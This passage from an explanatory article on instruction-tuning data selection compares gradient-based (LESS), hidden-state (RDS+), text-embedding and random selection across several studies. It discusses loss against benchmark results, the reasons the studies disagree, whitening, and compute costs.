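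### Which features predict loss, and which predict performance

Nayak and colleagues tested separately how well similarity to the query set predicts loss and how well it predicts benchmark performance. They compared LESS gradients, RDS+ hidden states and vectors from GTR-T5, a small model made for comparing texts. The pool was the 200,000-example sample from Ivison and colleagues, reduced to about 198,000 by removing examples whose answers were cut off. For each of five tasks and each kind of feature, they proceeded as follows:

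1. Put all candidates in order with the round-robin rule.
2. Divide the ordered list into ten groups, from closest to the query set to farthest from it.
3. Fine-tune Llama-2-7B on the first 500 examples of each group.
4. Measure the model's query loss and its benchmark score.

With LESS gradients, query loss rose steadily from the group closest to the query set to the farthest, and the closest group had the lowest loss on every task. The other features showed no consistent pattern. The farthest group had the lowest loss on BBH with hidden states and on MMLU-Pro with GTR-T5 vectors.

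This is direct evidence that gradient similarity predicts the influence of training data, even after several approximations. But each model trained for only about eight steps (two epochs of 500 examples in minibatches of 128), which is close to the conditions where the one-step formula is most reliable.

When LESS ranked the candidates, benchmark performance also tended to fall from the closest group to the farthest, with a strong correlation on four of the five tasks. Within a single ranking, then, a higher score usually meant better data. But on four of the five tasks, the closest group chosen with GTR-T5 vectors led to better performance than the closest group chosen with LESS, even though the GTR-T5 group had a much higher query loss.

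One possible reason is that the test prompts differed from the query examples. Nayak and colleagues measured query loss on single examples, but the test prompts for BBH, GSM8K and TyDiQA included worked examples showing the answer format. Training data that mainly teaches this format would lower the query loss, but might help little on a test whose prompts already show it. The experiment did not test this explanation.

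Nayak and colleagues divided the closest group into ten smaller groups and repeated the experiment. LESS still predicted the order of the smaller groups' query losses well, but their benchmark scores were similar. Many different selections from the top tenth of the pool seem about equally useful, so errors in ranking those candidates may not matter much.

In another experiment, the researchers varied the budget from 500 to 10,000 examples and used the round-robin rule for every kind of feature. LESS had the lowest query loss on every task at every budget, while hidden states and GTR-T5 vectors sometimes had a higher loss than random selection. Benchmark results were again more mixed. LESS did best on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, and RDS+ did best on GSM8K. On Codex, random selection was competitive at larger budgets.

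LESS also selected shorter examples than the other two methods for all five tasks. Nayak and colleagues suspect that longer examples help explain why selection by hidden states or GTR-T5 vectors remains competitive as the budget grows. If so, example length would be another reason that data can improve a model's answers without lowering its query loss much.

Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Olmo-3-7B. Gradient similarity still predicted query loss in all four. It predicted performance on BBH and Codex less well for SmolLM3 and Qwen3, which were pretrained on very large amounts of data for their size. LESS was still the best of the three kinds of features on most tasks. On MMLU-Pro, however, the untuned Qwen3-4B beat every fine-tuned version. They think either that the model had nothing left to learn from the pool or that test questions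 had leaked into its pretraining data.

Changing the pool to Dolci Instruct had a larger effect. LESS still predicted query loss reliably, but selection by hidden states or GTR-T5 vectors often matched or beat it on BBH, Codex and GSM8K, and random selection was competitive at larger budgets. LESS remained ahead with every model only on TyDiQA. The link between gradient similarity and loss therefore seems to hold much more widely than LESS's advantage in performance.

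### Why the studies disagree

The table gives average scores for LESS, hidden states and random selection from the three studies that published them. The averages cover different benchmarks, so only differences within a row are meaningful.

| Study | Pool | Selected | Model | Random | Hidden states | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | 270,000 | 13,500 | Llama-2-7B | 46.0 | 42.8 | 49.3 |
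| Ivison and colleagues | 200,000 | 10,000 | Llama-2-7B | 42.2 | 46.4 | 44.2 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 200,000 | 10,000 | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8 | 63.0 | 61.2 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. In the results of Ivison and colleagues, LESS averages 48.7 on MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH, compared with 47.3 for RDS+ and 45.6 for balanced random selection. This lead matches the original study's finding, but here it is entirely due to TyDiQA. LESS also did well on TyDiQA in every experiment by Nayak and colleagues, whereas Jiao and colleagues didn't include that benchmark.

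TyDiQA may suit LESS for two reasons. First, its questions are in nine languages, and the other methods can match a query's language instead of its task, as in the Bengali example. Second, its answers are short phrases from the passage, so lowering the loss on the reference answer probably improves the score more directly than it would for a long solution.

Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. Nayak and colleagues used the same sample of Tulu 2, the same model and the same round-robin rule as Ivison and colleagues, but LESS did better than RDS+ on BBH and worse on GSM8K in one study, and the reverse was true in the other. In Ivison and colleagues' study, both differences were less than a point and came from single runs.

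The method of computing hidden-state similarity matters, but it can't explain the whole reversal. When Ivison and colleagues used only the last token's hidden state, as Xia and colleagues had done, the average fell from 46.4 to 45.4, which was still above LESS. Jiao and colleagues also found a difference of about one point between the two versions. In the original LESS study, the last-token method was more than three points worse than random selection. That study also used a different pool and ranked candidates by their highest score for any subtask instead of using round-robin. The ranking method may have contributed to the reversal.

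The studies also tested different versions of LESS. Xia and colleagues used four checkpoints, Ivison and colleagues three, and Jiao and colleagues one. Ivison and colleagues updated all the model's parameters in the final training run, although they had computed the LESS scores from LoRA gradients. This mismatch could have made the scores less accurate, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

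LESS also beat random selection on the newer models that Min and colleagues used to test GIST, with the original pool and benchmarks. Newer models therefore don't fully explain why LESS did worse in other studies, and the pool and the tasks probably play a large part.

Selection can help more when few examples in the pool are useful for the task. About 70% of the 5.8 million examples used by Ivison and colleagues came from one source, Open Orca, so a random sample is mostly Open Orca. Drawing equally from all sources corrects part of this imbalance without any scoring, and in the 200,000-example experiment it raised the AlpacaEval score from 18.4 to 33.2. Random selection gave strong results with Dolci Instruct, which Nayak and colleagues attribute to careful curation that left less useless material to remove.

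Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, tested whether selected data improve a larger model, the 16-billion-parameter Ling-mini-2.0. They selected from two million examples of real fine-tuning data for that model. The scores are averages over four benchmarks and five runs.

| Selection | 70,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
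|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| RDS+ | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| Whitened hidden states | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Whole pool | 83.3 | 83.3 |

RDS+ had no advantage over random selection here, so its success with the Tulu pools doesn't carry over to every pool. Tingyu Xia and colleagues had already subtitled their 2024 paper on large-scale data selection "Random Selection Is Almost All You Need".

Whitening made the hidden states useful again. It subtracts the average hidden state from each one and rescales the results so that they vary equally in all directions. Otherwise, features that all texts share can dominate the cosine. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. Whitening took little compute and raised the average score by about 1.5 points, more than many of the reported differences between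 gradient and hidden-state methods. Shu and colleagues did not test a gradient method, which they consider too compute-intensive at this scale.

### Counting the cost of scoring

The comparisons so far give each method the same number of training examples, but they don't count the computation used to choose those examples. Ivison and colleagues estimate that a forward pass through a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations per token, which is enough to compute a hidden state. A gradient also requires a backward pass, which brings the total to about $6N$.

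Let $P$ be the number of examples in the pool, $B$ the budget and $T$ the number of tokens per example. Two epochs of training on the selected data then take $12NTB$ operations. Computing hidden states for the pool takes $2NTP$, and computing gradients at three checkpoints takes $18NTP$. Relative to training, the cost of scoring is

$$\frac{2NTP}{12NTB}=\frac{P}{6B}\quad\text{for hidden states},\qquad \frac{18NTP}{12NTB}=\frac{3P}{2B}\quad\text{for gradients}$$

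The table applies this to a model with seven billion parameters, a pool of 200,000 examples, a budget of 10,000 and the maximum length of 2,048 tokens.

| Step | Operations | Relative to training |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the selected data | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| Scoring by hidden states | 5.7 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 |
| Scoring by gradients | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ | 30 |

This estimate leaves out the warm-up run for LESS. It also leaves out the comparison of the stored vectors, which takes little compute. Ivison and colleagues' estimate for RDS+ is higher because their formula counts the forward pass over the pool twice.

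The total compute used by RDS+ is enough to train on 43,000 random examples for two epochs, and the total used by LESS is enough to train on all 200,000 examples for about three. So when a selection serves only one task and one model, LESS should be compared with training on the full pool. In the original experiments, LESS almost tied with full-pool training on both Llama-2 models and clearly beat it on Mistral-7B.

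Jiao and colleagues estimate a smaller gap because they used LoRA and a single checkpoint. Frozen weights need no gradients of their own, which reduces the compute for a forward and backward pass to about $4N$ per token. Including training, they estimate that hidden-state selection takes 6 times as much compute as random selection, and gradient selection takes 11 times as much. On one L40S GPU, scoring took about 4 hours with hidden states and 9 hours with gradients, and training took 1.5 hours.

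Scoring takes less computation relative to training as more examples are selected. Choosing 10,000 examples from 5.8 million with hidden states takes about 97 times as much computation as training on the 10,000, but the ratio falls to 3 for 326,000 examples and about 1 for a million. Ivison and colleagues compared RDS+ with balanced random selection at equal total computation and found that RDS+ started to do better at about 326,000 examples. With gradients at three checkpoints, scoring to select a million examples would still take almost nine times as much computation as training on them.

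Scoring takes less compute per task when several tasks share the same stored features. If seven tasks share one store of gradients for the 200,000 examples, scoring takes about 4.3 times as much compute per task as training. With shared hidden states, it takes about half as much compute as training. Small proxy models can also reduce the compute needed for either kind of feature, so gradients still require about nine times as much compute as hidden states if both methods use the same model and LESS uses three checkpoints.
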